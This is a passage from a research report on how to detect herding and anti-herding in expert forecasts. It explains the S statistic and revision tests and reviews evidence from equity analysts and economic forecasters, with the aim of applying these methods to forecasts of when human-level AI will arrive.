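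The mean is the same as in Morris and Shin's model, so experts report means that are too similar. They also report variances that are too large, because a wider distribution covers more of what the others might say. In the example with r = 0.5, the forecaster's honest distribution would have a standard deviation of 7.1 years, but she reports 8.6. Her 10th to 90th percentile range should be 2031 to 2049, but the range she reports is 2031 to 2053. A reader who looks only at her early dates would miss nearly all of this distortion.

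The widths of the forecasters' distributions help to detect herding. If forecasters give only dates, honest forecasters whose common information is twice as precise would give the same dates as the herding forecasters in the example. Jia and colleagues proved that infinitely many combinations of herding and information quality fit a set of single dates, however many experts answer. With full distributions, only two combinations fit, and asking several questions can show which is right if the level of herding is the same across them but the quality of information differs. In one of their simulations, the true value of r was 0.1, but the forecasts for a single question were also consistent with 0.31.

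The extra evidence is in the widths: honest experts with equally good information all report the same variance, whereas a herding expert's reported variance grows with the squared distance between the private signal and the common information. This pattern can be faint. At r = 0.5 in the example, an expert whose signal agrees with the common information reports a standard deviation of 8.5 years, and one whose signal is twenty years away reports 9.2. In an AI survey, rounding alone could hide this difference. Someone who expects HLMI in 2100 will also tend to give a wider range than someone who expects it in 2030, whether or not either herds.

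Jia and colleagues applied the model to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and concluded that experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts. Estimated herding was lower and steadier at horizons of four and five years. Gemmi and Valchev, however, found that forecasters in the Philadelphia survey try to stand out. The 19% estimate can't settle this disagreement because the model restricts r to values between 0 and 1, which rules out anti-herding. Allowing for herding improved the prediction of held-out forecasts on only 45% of the European questions, although the average fit was better.

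*Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) extended the approach to repeated forecasts by people whose information partly overlaps, which is closer to how a panel forecasting AI works. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for AI forecasts.

### Which incentives AI forecasters face

The claims below about particular groups of AI forecasters are inferred from the models and from other fields, unless a study of the group is named.

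An anonymous respondent to ESPAI has no reputation at stake and no prize to win, so the models give her no reason to misreport. They also give her no reason to think hard, which makes noise a bigger worry than herding. But anonymity doesn't guarantee honesty, since the Philadelphia survey in which Gemmi and Valchev found people trying to stand out is also anonymous. They explain that its respondents also make forecasts under their own names and, for convenience, give the survey the same numbers. They found no such distortion in the forecasts that the Federal Reserve makes for its own use and releases only five years later. Most authors at AI conferences have never published a date for HLMI, so this problem probably affects only the few ESPAI respondents who have.

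Leaders of AI laboratories have a direct interest in what people believe about AI progress. In the model by Marinovic and colleagues, a reward for optimism shifts every forecast in the same direction, regardless of the consensus. They give the example of company managers who benefit when the market thinks their firm has good prospects. Predicting an early date for advanced AI could similarly help a laboratory raise money and recruit staff. However, a leader who expects alarming dates to bring regulation might prefer to sound moderate. An early date isn't necessarily a distortion, because the leader may have seen results that nobody outside the laboratory has, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a forecast reflects such results or is meant to promote the laboratory.

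People who forecast professionally or as a serious hobby care about their scores. Scoring rules that reward accuracy encourage honest reports, but a ranking or a prize for first place favours anti-herding. Scores matter less on questions that won't resolve for decades, so a forecaster known for good short-term predictions might stay close to the community's aggregate on these to protect her reputation. Forecasters also have an incentive to favour early dates, because someone who bets on an early date may be proved right soon, while someone who bets against it has to wait. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that Metaculus forecasters substantially inflate their predictions when an event can occur early. If many forecasters do this, they share a bias but aren't herding.

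For public commentators, the contest model seems the best fit. Someone who alone predicted a breakthrough will be famous for it, and few people keep track of failed predictions, so commentators should tend to exaggerate. But many also write for a community whose approval they value, as in Morris and Shin's model, which predicts herding. Both incentives can affect the same person. A commentator may stay within two years of her friends' predicted dates while all of them are twenty years away from the average survey respondent, so she would look like a herder compared with her friends but an anti-herder compared with the survey.

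## Testing forecasts against outcomes: the evidence on equity analysts

A forecaster's distance from the consensus is weak evidence of whether she has herded, even when it is clear which consensus to use, because forecasters with good private information should depart from it more than those with poor information.

Suppose the consensus has a typical error of ten years. Anna has an equally good private signal, which should get half the weight in her forecast, but she herds slightly and gives it 45%. Ben's private signal has a typical error of twenty years and should get only 20% of the weight, but he exaggerates and gives it 25%. Over many forecasts, Anna's typical distance from the consensus is 6.4 years and Ben's is 5.6. Anyone who measured herding by distance from the consensus would wrongly conclude that Ben herds more than Anna.

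Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, derived the general result and found the same pattern among stock analysts. Analysts with better private information made forecasts further from the consensus but exaggerated less.

Researchers can test for herding better when they know the outcomes. Analysts at brokerage firms publish dated forecasts of companies' earnings per share, and the companies report the actual figures within months. For each forecast, a researcher can look up what other analysts were predicting the day before and what the company eventually earned. Nobody can do this yet for HLMI, but the same tests work for any AI question that resolves soon enough.

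### The S statistic

The test that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati published in 2006 requires only whether a forecast was above or below the consensus and whether it was above or below the outcome.

An honest forecaster in this test reports her median, the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If her beliefs are sound, her forecasts will be too high half the time. The same must be true of her above-consensus forecasts alone, because she knew the consensus when she made them. If 60% of those were too high, she could have done better by lowering her forecast whenever it was above the consensus.

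A forecaster who herds is no longer equally likely to be too early or too late. In the earlier example, the consensus for HLMI is 2045 and the forecaster's honest median is 2040, with a typical error of about seven years. If she publishes mid-2042 to stay near the others, her own beliefs imply only a 36% chance that HLMI will arrive later than she said, so her forecast will probably prove too late even though it is earlier than the consensus. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and publishes late 2038, that chance is 57%.

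Let F be the forecast, C the consensus and A the actual outcome. The S statistic is

S = ½ × [P(F > A, given F > C) + P(F < A, given F < C)]

Researchers estimate the two probabilities by counting, and leave out forecasts that were exactly right. Honest forecasts give an S of one half. A lower value suggests herding and a higher one anti-herding.

Suppose ten forecasts lie above the consensus and four of them exceed the outcome, while ten lie below the consensus and four of them fall short of the outcome. Both frequencies are 0.4, so S is 0.4, which suggests herding. But twenty forecasts are too few to distinguish herding from luck. Even if their errors were independent, S would have a standard error of 0.11, so honest forecasters would often score 0.4 by chance. It would take about a hundred independent forecasts to put 0.4 two standard errors below one half.

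### Why the test averages two sides

Forecasters often all miss in the same direction, because something unforeseeable happens or because they are all too optimistic. Suppose a sudden recession lowers every company's profits, and 80% of honest forecasts turn out too high, whichever side of the consensus they were on. The two frequencies are then 0.8 and 0.2, so S is still one half.

A simple count of the forecasts that missed the outcome in the same direction as they departed from the consensus would not work. If 70% of forecasts were above the consensus, and 80% of forecasts were too high whether they were above or below it, the count would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and honest analysts would appear to be anti-herding.

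*Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) found that 83% of earnings forecasts in Germany in 1998 were too high. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86.0% exceeded actual earnings, while only 18.5% of those below the consensus fell short of actual earnings. The average of these two proportions is 0.523, which indicates mild anti-herding.

The same averaging protects S against mismatched definitions. If analysts forecast earnings before some cost that the database deducts, all their forecasts will look too high, but S will hardly change. The averaging also protects S when forecasters report the mean of a lopsided distribution instead of its median. That matters for forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, because people who allow for a small chance that it takes centuries have a mean much later than their median.

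However, a large shared error pulls S towards one half even when forecasters herd or anti-herd. If every forecast misses on the same side, S is exactly one half however the forecasters behaved. The shared error partly explains why the 1998 figure was the lowest of the twelve years that Naujoks and colleagues studied, but it probably doesn't fully explain it. If errors were roughly normal, removing the shared part would raise S only to about 0.54, still below the figure for every other year except perhaps 1994.

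S also doesn't measure whether the consensus is accurate. Analysts who are all far too optimistic can still exaggerate their differences from each other, which will give them an S above one half.

### Measuring the size of the bias

S compares only directions. A regression of the forecast error on the distance from the consensus also uses the amounts. Suppose a forecaster's private signal is y, the weight it deserves is h, and the weight she gives it is k. Her forecast is

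F = C + k(y − C)

and the best estimate of the outcome is C + h(y − C). Her expected error, outcome minus forecast, is therefore (h − k)(y − C). A researcher can't observe y, but y − C equals (F − C)/k, so

expected value of (A − F) = (h/k − 1) × (F − C)

The regression slope is h/k − 1. It is zero for honest forecasters, positive for those who herd and negative for those who anti-herd. Chen and Jiang define the error as forecast minus outcome, so their published slopes have the opposite sign from those here.

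If all the errors are normal, S also follows from h and k:

S = ½ + (1/π) × arctan((k − h) / √(h(1 − h)))

The incentives in the HLMI example would then produce these results, given enough resolved questions of the same kind:

| Incentive | Weight on private signal (k); deserved weight is 0.50 | S | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reputation, trusting evaluators | 0.25 | 0.35 | +1.00 |
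| Agreement, r = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | +0.50 |
| Winner-takes-all contest | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.19 |

The regression measures the size of the bias better, but a few wild forecasts or data-entry errors can distort it. In S, every forecast counts once, however far off it was.

### Most earnings forecasters exaggerate

Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts do not herd. The analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings between 1989 and 2001 overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

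Naujoks and colleagues repeated the test on 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings from 1994 to 2005. For each forecast, they built the consensus from other analysts' latest forecasts over the previous 90 days, excluding same-day forecasts, which the analyst might not have seen. S was 0.583 (95% confidence interval 0.579 to 0.586) and was above one half in every year.

Honest analysts would have scored 50%, so a score of 58% does not mean that 58% of the forecasts were biased. How much exaggeration the score implies depends on how good the analysts' private information was. Under the normal model, an S of 0.583 means that they gave this information about 27% too much weight if it deserved half the total weight, but about 80% too much if it deserved only a tenth.

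The German analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed a company. S was 0.564 for the companies with the fewest analysts and 0.610 for those with the most, as one would expect if analysts were competing for attention. However, Bernhardt and colleagues had found the opposite in the United States, so the number of analysts following a company does not reliably predict how much they exaggerate.

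Naujoks and colleagues found significant anti-herding even in forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, the German exchange's segment for young growth companies, although many people blamed herding analysts for the technology bubble around 2000. This suggests that the analysts weren't hiding private doubts or hopes to stay close to each other. It doesn't rule out that they fed the bubble, because S is designed to be unaffected by optimism that they shared. AI forecasters in a boom could likewise anti-herd around a consensus date that was far too early.

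Chen and Jiang studied 1,367,599 forecasts of American companies' quarterly earnings between 1985 and 2001. Their slope, with the sign used here, was −0.19, so analysts overweighted private information by about 23%. The winner-takes-all contest in the table has the same slope, but the match depends on the example's equal precisions and isn't evidence that analysts are in such a contest.

Chen and Jiang found that 50.6% of the forecasts were either above both the consensus and the outcome or below both, an excess over 50% that they call economically negligible. But this figure pools forecasts above the consensus with those below it. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 67.4% were also above the outcome, while 41.2% of those below the consensus were also below the outcome. The average of these two rates is 54.3%, a clearer sign of anti-herding.

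The huge sample is less informative than it looks, because forecasts for companies in the same industry and quarter share many of the same surprises. Chen and Jiang therefore treated each combination of industry and quarter as a cluster when they calculated standard errors. There were roughly 4,500 clusters, about 0.33% of the number of forecasts. The problem is much worse for an AI panel with hundreds of members and a dozen resolved questions.

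### Favourable and unfavourable news

General optimism among analysts would also produce the gap between 67.4% and 41.2%, so the gap alone isn't enough to conclude that they exaggerate good news and herd when they have bad news.

The regression gives better evidence, because constant optimism changes its intercept but not its slope. Chen and Jiang ran it separately for forecasts above the consensus, where the slope was −0.75, and below it, where the slope was +0.14. The formula implies that analysts gave favourable private information four times the weight it deserved and unfavourable private information about 12% too little. The factor of four is hard to take literally, but the difference in direction between the two errors is striking.

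Analysts also leaned further towards good news when their employer had a business relationship with the company, such as helping it sell shares. Chen and Jiang take this as a sign that the bias is partly deliberate. The same forecaster can therefore herd or anti-herd depending on which way her evidence points, and a single S for all her forecasts would hide this.

### Why analysts exaggerate

Anti-herding as measured by S need not be strategic, since overconfidence can also cause it.

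To separate the explanations, Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast fell on the same side of the consensus as the outcome. Exaggerating moves a forecast further from the consensus but leaves it on the same side, so this measure depends only on the quality of the analyst's private information.

The researchers reasoned that if past success made analysts overconfident, analysts would exaggerate more after a good run, whatever their true ability. But among analysts with equally good records, the less able ones exaggerated more. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded shares, where a bold forecast can bring their firm more commission. Both results favour deliberate exaggeration over overconfidence. However, careless analysts would also produce the first result, because noise makes forecasts land on the wrong side more often and can itself look like anti-herding.

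Naujoks and colleagues note that S can also be misleading if analysts' forecasts influence the earnings that companies report. If a company uses its freedom in accounting to bring reported earnings closer to the consensus, honest analysts who had departed from the consensus will overshoot too often, and S will rise above one half. They also warn of the opposite error. If analysts simply repeat the last reported earnings with a small adjustment towards the likely future value, S will suggest herding when the real fault is lazy forecasting. They checked for this and found no sign of it in their sample as a whole.

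Revenue is probably harder than earnings for a company to adjust, so revenue forecasts are a useful comparison. Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, examined how American analysts revise these forecasts. Taipliadis first estimated what a forecaster would predict if she saw only public news and interpreted it correctly, then split each analyst's revision into a response to public news, a response to private news, and a correction of her earlier distance from this benchmark.

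If analysts respond correctly, none of these parts should predict the remaining error. In 421,785 revisions made about one quarter ahead, the coefficient on the private part was −0.73, so when analysts raised a forecast by 1% because of private news, only about 0.27% was warranted on average. The coefficient on the public part was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Three quarters ahead, the coefficients were −0.65 and 0.09, so analysts also responded too weakly to public news.

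Taipliadis used these estimates, taken only from earlier data, to correct analysts' later forecasts, and the corrected versions were more accurate than the originals. Corrections from a model that treated public and private news alike did not improve accuracy. The result is strong evidence that analysts stray too far from the benchmark, but weaker evidence about why. The private part is whatever the public part and the correction leave unexplained, so it includes noise. Shrinking noisy forecasts towards a good benchmark would also make them more accurate.

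### The evidence for herding

Other researchers have concluded that analysts do herd. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that poor or bold forecasts harm the careers of inexperienced analysts more than those of experienced ones, and that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus. This fits the reputational models, in which an error does more damage to a forecaster's reputation when others did not make it too.

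Evidence that analysts are penalized for bold forecasts does not show that their forecasts are biased. Analysts may also be rewarded for standing out, and if the reward outweighs the penalty, they may exaggerate how much they differ from the consensus. An honest forecaster with little private information would also stay near the consensus, which may explain why inexperienced analysts do.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classed a forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had been accurate before or worked for large brokerages, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones.

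The label "herding" is misleading here. Suppose an analyst has forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, the consensus is $2.20, and new evidence moves her honest estimate to $2.10. Her new forecast counts as herding because it lies between her old one and the consensus. The greater accuracy of bold forecasts is also consistent with exaggeration. Analysts with strong evidence will be bold more often, and their forecasts can be more accurate than other people's even if they move further than the evidence justifies. Clement and Tse also found that errors were more closely related to revisions in the herding group, which is harder to reconcile with the anti-herding studies because it suggests that at least some analysts hold back part of what they know.

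Huang, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) reached the most direct contrary result in *Who Herds? Who Doesn't?*, estimating that more than 60% of analysts herd in their earnings forecasts. One version of their method uses actual earnings plus a random error in place of what an analyst believed, which seems a weak substitute. In the HLMI example, the true date typically lies ten years from the consensus, but an honest forecast lies only seven years from it because the forecaster doesn't know the outcome and gives the consensus some weight. Comparing her forecast with the outcome could therefore make her look like a herder.

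Analysts influence each other's forecasts. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, estimated that when one analyst issues a forecast above another's latest one, the second analyst raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. They tried to separate this influence from news that reached both analysts, and found no support for herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns. An adjustment of this size is herding only if it gives the other analyst's forecast more weight than it deserves.

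### Recommendations and share prices

The best evidence for herding concerns analysts' share recommendations, which usually have five levels, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". A recommendation has no outcome as clear as an earnings figure, so *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) tested for herding using investors' reactions instead.

In their model, an analyst changes a recommendation only when her private evidence is strong enough, because a wrong call hurts her more than a right one helps. If she also prefers to stay near the consensus, she needs stronger evidence to move away from it and weaker evidence to move towards it. Investors who understand this react more strongly to a change that moves away from the consensus. If she has no such preference, the size of the price reaction should not depend on the consensus.

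Jegadeesh and Kim tested this on 49,255 one-level changes in recommendations between 1993 and 2005. On the day of a change, the share price moved about 2.05% in the same direction, plus 0.75 percentage points for every level the new recommendation was beyond the consensus. An upgrade that ended one level above the consensus therefore raised the price by about 2.8%, while one that ended a level below raised it by about 1.3%.

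The effect was larger for downgrades, when an analyst who stands alone also risks annoying the company, and smaller when analysts already disagreed widely. The effect remained when Jegadeesh and Kim excluded changes made near earnings announcements or soon after another analyst's change, which makes shared news a less likely explanation.

But the test assumes that investors interpret the recommendations correctly and that analysts who move away from the consensus are no better informed than those who move towards it. Clement and Tse's results for earnings forecasts suggest that analysts who move away may be better informed, in which case investors should react more strongly to their recommendations even if every analyst is honest. Jegadeesh and Kim found that herding did not differ by experience and was greater at large brokerages, so the usual signs of a well-informed analyst don't resolve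 the question.

### How both findings can be right

An analyst can exaggerate her earnings forecast and still herd in her recommendation. Earnings forecasts come in cents, so if she believes a company will earn $2.22 a share when everyone else expects $2.20, she can publish $2.24 and stand out at little risk. In her recommendation, she can only disagree by a whole level. If she is slightly more pessimistic than colleagues who say "buy", but not enough to say "hold", she also says "buy" and nobody learns of her doubts. For the same reason, cascades form more easily when choices are coarse.

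The rewards for earnings forecasts and stock recommendations also differ. Companies report earnings within months, so an analyst can soon be seen to be right when others were wrong, as in the contest model. Whether a "buy" was right depends on the period chosen and on how the rest of the market did, so a lone wrong recommendation may hurt her reputation more than a lone right one helps it. AI researchers might show the same split between the exact dates they forecast and the open letters they sign, though nobody seems to have checked.

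How quickly and publicly outcomes arrive may matter even for forecasts of the same kind. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, compared 16,687 forecasts of earnings with the same number of forecasts of capital spending, made by the same analysts for the same companies on the same dates. They regressed the forecast error on the analyst's latest revision. The slope was +0.058 for earnings, so analysts had revised too little, and −0.072 for capital spending, so they had revised too much.

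Their explanation is that people enjoy believing their information is good, and let themselves believe it more when mistakes harm them less. Investors watch earnings closely, whereas errors about capital spending take longer to emerge and matter less to an analyst's career. Forecasts for more distant years also fit this explanation. The slope was +0.042 for earnings one or two years ahead but −0.110 for three or more years ahead, although the second estimate is imprecise.

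Overreacting to news differs from anti-herding, because the news may be public and move all forecasts together. Banerjee and colleagues assume, without testing it, that analysts want to stay near the consensus. If their explanation applies to AI, people who forecast HLMI decades ahead would overreact to each new model release. Reputational models can instead predict that forecasters without feedback stay at the consensus. Earnings forecasts can't show which prediction is right, because even the longest resolve within a few years.

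## Testing how forecasts are revised: the evidence on economic forecasters

The S statistic and the forecast-error regression both need outcomes, which won't be available for HLMI until it arrives. Economists have another test that needs only two successive forecasts of the same event from each person. Many such forecasts are available from professional economists, who forecast the same year's growth or inflation every month or quarter in several surveys.

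### The revision test

Suppose a forecaster says 2040 in January, when the consensus is 2045, and answers the same question again in July. If her January forecast made full use of what she knew, including the consensus, she had no reason to expect to move it later in one direction rather than the other. Only news should change her forecast, and she can't predict news. Her distance from the consensus in January should therefore not predict her revision in July.

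The revision test checks this with a regression. Let F₁ be her first forecast, F₂ her later one, and C the consensus she could see when she made the first:

F₂ − F₁ = a + b(F₁ − C) + error

If forecasters use their information well, b is zero. A negative b means they later move towards the consensus they had departed from, which researchers usually interpret as herding. A positive b means they move further away, which suggests anti-herding.

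This interpretation has problems even without noise. A forecaster whose evidence supports 2040 may say mid-2042 both times to stay near the others. She herds both times, but her revision is zero. A negative slope is also ambiguous. She may give an honest 2040 in January and then move to mid-2042 in July to be closer to the others, which is herding. Or she may exaggerate in January by saying 2038 and return to an honest 2040 in July, in which case her only misreport was anti-herding.

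The forecast-error regression has almost the same form, with the outcome in place of the second forecast, but researchers take a negative slope in it as a sign of anti-herding. A second forecast made shortly before the event will be close to the outcome, so the two regressions become nearly the same test, even though researchers interpret their slopes in opposite ways.

### Imitation among growth forecasters

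Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, ran an early version of the test on forecasts of GDP growth in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for 1993 to 1996. The data came from Consensus Economics, which polls forecasters every month about growth in the current year and the next, so each forecaster can predict a given year's growth up to 24 times.

They regressed each forecast on the same forecaster's previous forecast, the previous month's group mean and the previous month's spread. If the weights on the first two sum to one, this is equivalent to the revision test. For example, one British forecaster put a weight of 0.66 on its own previous forecast and 0.34 on the group mean, so it moved about a third of the way to the mean each month.

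The group mean had a significant positive weight for 19 of the 31 forecasters of British growth. In Japan, two of the ten forecasters followed the mean so closely that their own previous forecasts had no detectable influence. The 17 American forecasters behaved similarly enough to be pooled, and they put a weight of only 0.04 on the mean, compared with 0.85 on their own previous forecasts.

Gallo and colleagues suspected that forecasters paid too much attention to each other and too little to the economy, which could lead them to converge on the wrong number. In December 1995, forecasts of American growth for that year ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, and the first official figure was 2.1%. But poor early data, or a change in how statisticians calculate growth, would have misled independent forecasters in the same way.

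A forecaster sees January's group mean only after submitting her own January forecast, so the mean is new information to her, and some movement towards it is justified.

Reslow (2019), in *Inefficient Use of Competitors' Forecasts?*, used 179,310 forecasts of growth and inflation by 591 firms in ten countries to measure how much weight forecasters should give their competitors' forecasts. When firms updated a forecast, they put a weight of about 0.82 on their own previous forecast and 0.20 on the average of their competitors' forecasts. Their updates would have been most accurate with weights of 0.05 on their own previous forecast and 0.92 on the competitors' average.

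So the firms moved towards the consensus, and they would count as herding in a test that looked only at direction. But they moved much less than the evidence justified, which is closer to anti-herding under the strict definition. The optimal weights are less extreme than they look, because if 18 forecasters are equally good, the other 17 together deserve 17 times the weight of any one of them, and the surveys had about 20 forecasters per country.

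### Age, reputation and crises

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont looked for the effect of reputation in a different way, by testing whether forecasters' distance from the consensus changed with age. If forecasters care only about accuracy, age shouldn't affect that distance. In the forecasts that *Business Week* collected, forecasters of American output growth moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of extra experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine, and their forecasts became less accurate.

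Lamont's results suggest that forecasters stay cautious until they are established, like the inexperienced stock analysts whose careers suffer more from bold forecasts. Concern for reputation could have had the opposite effect, with young forecasters making a few wild predictions to get noticed and turning cautious once one proved right. The results don't show whether the young herd, the old anti-herd, or both. The older forecasters' loss of accuracy suggests that they strayed too far from the consensus, though they may simply have become more careless.

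Lamont's finding may not be general, either. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated his test on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey and got contradictory results. The paper points to a methodological difference between the two surveys, which may be that the Philadelphia survey is anonymous.

Crises may matter more than age. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, calculated S for 226,851 growth forecasts by 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries. For the current year's growth, S was significantly above one half in 20 countries and significantly below it in nine, including Argentina, Estonia, Mexico and Turkey. For the next year's growth, S was significantly above one half in 31 countries and significantly below it in five.

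Most of the countries with apparent herding were emerging economies, but income per head did not explain the difference, and crises explained it better. Rülke and colleagues used an index of how many of six kinds of crisis a country suffers in a year, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash. S averaged about 0.57 in calm years and fell by roughly 0.07 for each additional kind of crisis. A measure of how much forecasters had revised their forecasts gave a similar result, while a simple indicator of recession had no significant effect.

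A crisis causes a large error that all forecasters share, which pulls S towards one half even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Only the values below one half need another explanation. It would make sense for forecasters to stay closer to the consensus when they are least sure of themselves, but the statistical significance of these values is doubtful. The standard errors treat every forecast as independent, although Mexico's 3,492 forecasts for the current year concern growth in just 19 years. Mexico's forecasters also appeared to herd on the current year, with an S of 0.46, and to anti-herd on the next, with an S of 0.54.

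### How noise imitates herding

Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, listed 20 earlier studies, 19 of which reported herding or anti-herding. The older studies mostly reported herding and the newer ones mostly anti-herding. Clements showed that the usual tests can produce either result even when forecasters ignore one another.

In a simple version of the argument, each forecaster's distance from the consensus is the sum of a lasting difference, g, and one-off noise, v. The lasting difference comes from evidence that only she has, and it varies across forecasters with variance G. The noise has variance V. In the first round her distance is g + v₁. In the second round she has the same evidence but makes a fresh error, so her distance is g + v₂. Leaving aside news that moves everyone equally, her revision is v₂ − v₁.

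The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the right. The lasting difference has dropped out of the revision, and v₂ has nothing to do with the first distance, so the covariance is −V. The variance of the first distance is G + V. The slope is therefore

b = −V / (G + V)

If the lasting differences and the noise have equal variances, the slope is −0.5, so forecasters on average move halfway back to the consensus even though none of them has looked at it. For example, a forecaster whose evidence supports 2040 but who carelessly writes 2035 will probably write something closer to 2040 next time.

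The same noise has the opposite effect on the test that uses outcomes. If her lasting difference is well founded, the best estimate of the outcome is C + g, but her forecast is C + g + v₁. The outcome minus her forecast is then −v₁ plus an unpredictable surprise. The covariance of this error with her distance is again −V, so the slope is again −V / (G + V), but in this test a negative slope counts as anti-herding.

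| Typical size of noise, relative to lasting differences | Slope of both regressions | S statistic in the HLMI example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| One half | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Equal | −0.50 | 0.67 |
| Double | −0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors and a private signal as reliable as the consensus. Lasting differences in that example are typically about seven years, so noise of about four years would raise S to 0.58. Naujoks and colleagues found the same value among German stock analysts, so their result could reflect noise as easily as exaggeration.

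Clements proves the same result in a fuller model, where forecasters predict a changing quantity such as inflation and get private signals about its next value. Private information alone leaves both slopes at zero, but noise makes them negative, and they approach −1 as the noise grows.

In that paper, "noise" means any part of a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate, including the effects of using a poor model, fearing errors in one direction more than in the other, and giving one's own evidence the wrong weight. An overconfident forecaster who gives her own evidence too much weight therefore counts as noisy in that paper, but as anti-herding under the definition this report uses for AI forecasters.

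The result also depends on which survey's consensus the researcher uses. A survey's organisers publish the average only after everyone has answered, so a careful researcher compares each forecast with the consensus from the previous survey. If she uses the current survey's consensus instead, the slope in Clements's model is −1 even without noise. Suppose ten economists make different guesses about this quarter's inflation and therefore disagree about next quarter's. When the official figure for this quarter comes out, all ten replace their guesses with it, and their forecasts for next quarter move all the way to the centre because they have read the same statistic.

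Researchers can check for one-off noise if a panel has three rounds. An error in the first round has no effect on the revision between the second and third, so if forecasters' first-round distances from the consensus still predict that revision, such noise can't be the reason. Real herding would produce this pattern. If the consensus is 2045, a forecaster who moves halfway towards it each time goes from 2035 to 2040 to mid-2042, and her first-round distance of ten years predicts her later move of two and a half years.

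### Why slow updating looks like copying

The three-round check can't rule out slow updating. In work on growth forecasts, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues describe two main theories of how people form expectations. Forecasters who behave as either theory describes can appear to herd.

According to one theory, acquiring information takes time and effort, so forecasters update only occasionally. Suppose a research result in June justifies moving the forecast date of HLMI from 2045 to 2040. Nine of ten forecasters respond at once, which brings the consensus to 2040.5, but the tenth is busy and leaves her forecast at 2045. In July she reads the June result and changes her forecast to 2040. In the regression, her revision counts as a move toward a consensus that was four and a half years from her forecast, though she may never have seen another forecast. Using the previous month's consensus helps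 only partly, because some forecasters are several months behind.

Many economic forecasters update their forecasts infrequently. Rülke and colleagues report that in July 2012 only 24 of the 68 British forecasters in the Consensus Economics poll submitted updated figures. They also cite a questionnaire in which about 60% of the forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey said they updated their growth forecasts quarterly or less often.

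Slow updating might explain some of the apparent herding in crises. Suppose forecasters cut their forecasts below last month's consensus in a crash and raise them above it in the recovery, but not far enough either time. Over the two periods together, most forecasts will fall between the previous month's consensus and the outcome, which gives an S below one half.

The other theory holds that forecasters update constantly but always observe what they are forecasting with some error. Clements shows that the revision test then suggests herding and the forecast-error regression anti-herding, just as they do with noise. Because no official figure ever reveals the true value, other people's forecasts stay useful, and the forecasters in this model would be more accurate if they used them. AI researchers seem closer to this position than economists are, since nobody publishes a figure for how near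 HLMI is.

Reslow suggests that firms also revise slowly as a strategy to protect their credibility. A firm that predicted growth of 1% last month, and now sees that its competitors expect 3%, would have trouble explaining a jump to 3% when little has happened, so it can move in small steps instead. Reslow calculates that overconfidence could explain the slow revisions only if firms thought their own signals were about a hundred times as precise as a competitor's. The credibility explanation also fits the timing, because firms gave competitors' forecasts more weight as the outcome approached. One month before the end, they weighted their own previous forecast and the competitors' average about equally.

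A researcher who has publicly defended a date for HLMI may have the same reason to revise it gradually. If she accepted the others' view from the start but moved her date towards the consensus in small steps, she would appear to be deferring to them more and more over time.

### American forecasters, 1981 to 2013

Clements applied the tests to forecasts of inflation and output growth in the Philadelphia survey, running a separate regression for each of about 150 forecasters at each horizon. When the test of revisions used the consensus from the previous survey, it indicated herding for 57% to 67% of inflation forecasters and 34% to 59% of growth forecasters, depending on the horizon. It almost never indicated anti-herding.

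The forecast-error regression gave the opposite result for many of the same people. It indicated anti-herding for 58% to 66% of inflation forecasters and 30% to 58% of growth forecasters, and herding for at most 3%. One would expect these results from noise.

To decide between the explanations, Clements went back to the regression that Gallo and colleagues had used and tested whether the level of the consensus helps to predict a forecaster's next forecast after controlling for her distance from the consensus. In the model, noise leaves the coefficient on the consensus level at zero. The coefficient differed significantly from zero for 13% to 20% of forecasters, more than the 5% expected by chance but far fewer than in the other tests. Clements concluded that the forecasters differed mainly because of noise or slow updating and probably weren't herding.

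That conclusion seems too strong. If a forecaster moves halfway to the consensus each time, her next forecast depends only on her distance from it, so the extra coefficient is zero for her too. The test is unaffected by noise, but it can't detect this simplest form of herding. The results do support Clements's more cautious statement that the evidence for herding or anti-herding is "far from compelling".

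### Nine currencies

The most extensive recent application is to exchange rates. Allayioti and Garratt studied polls of professional forecasters from 1994 to 2024 in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper. The forecasts cover nine currencies against the dollar, with 25 to 49 forecasters per currency in an average month.

Their results resemble those for the Philadelphia survey. The table gives the share of forecasters with each result. The shares are ranges across horizons for Clements's data and averages across currencies and horizons for Allayioti and Garratt's.

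| Test and result | American inflation | American growth | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
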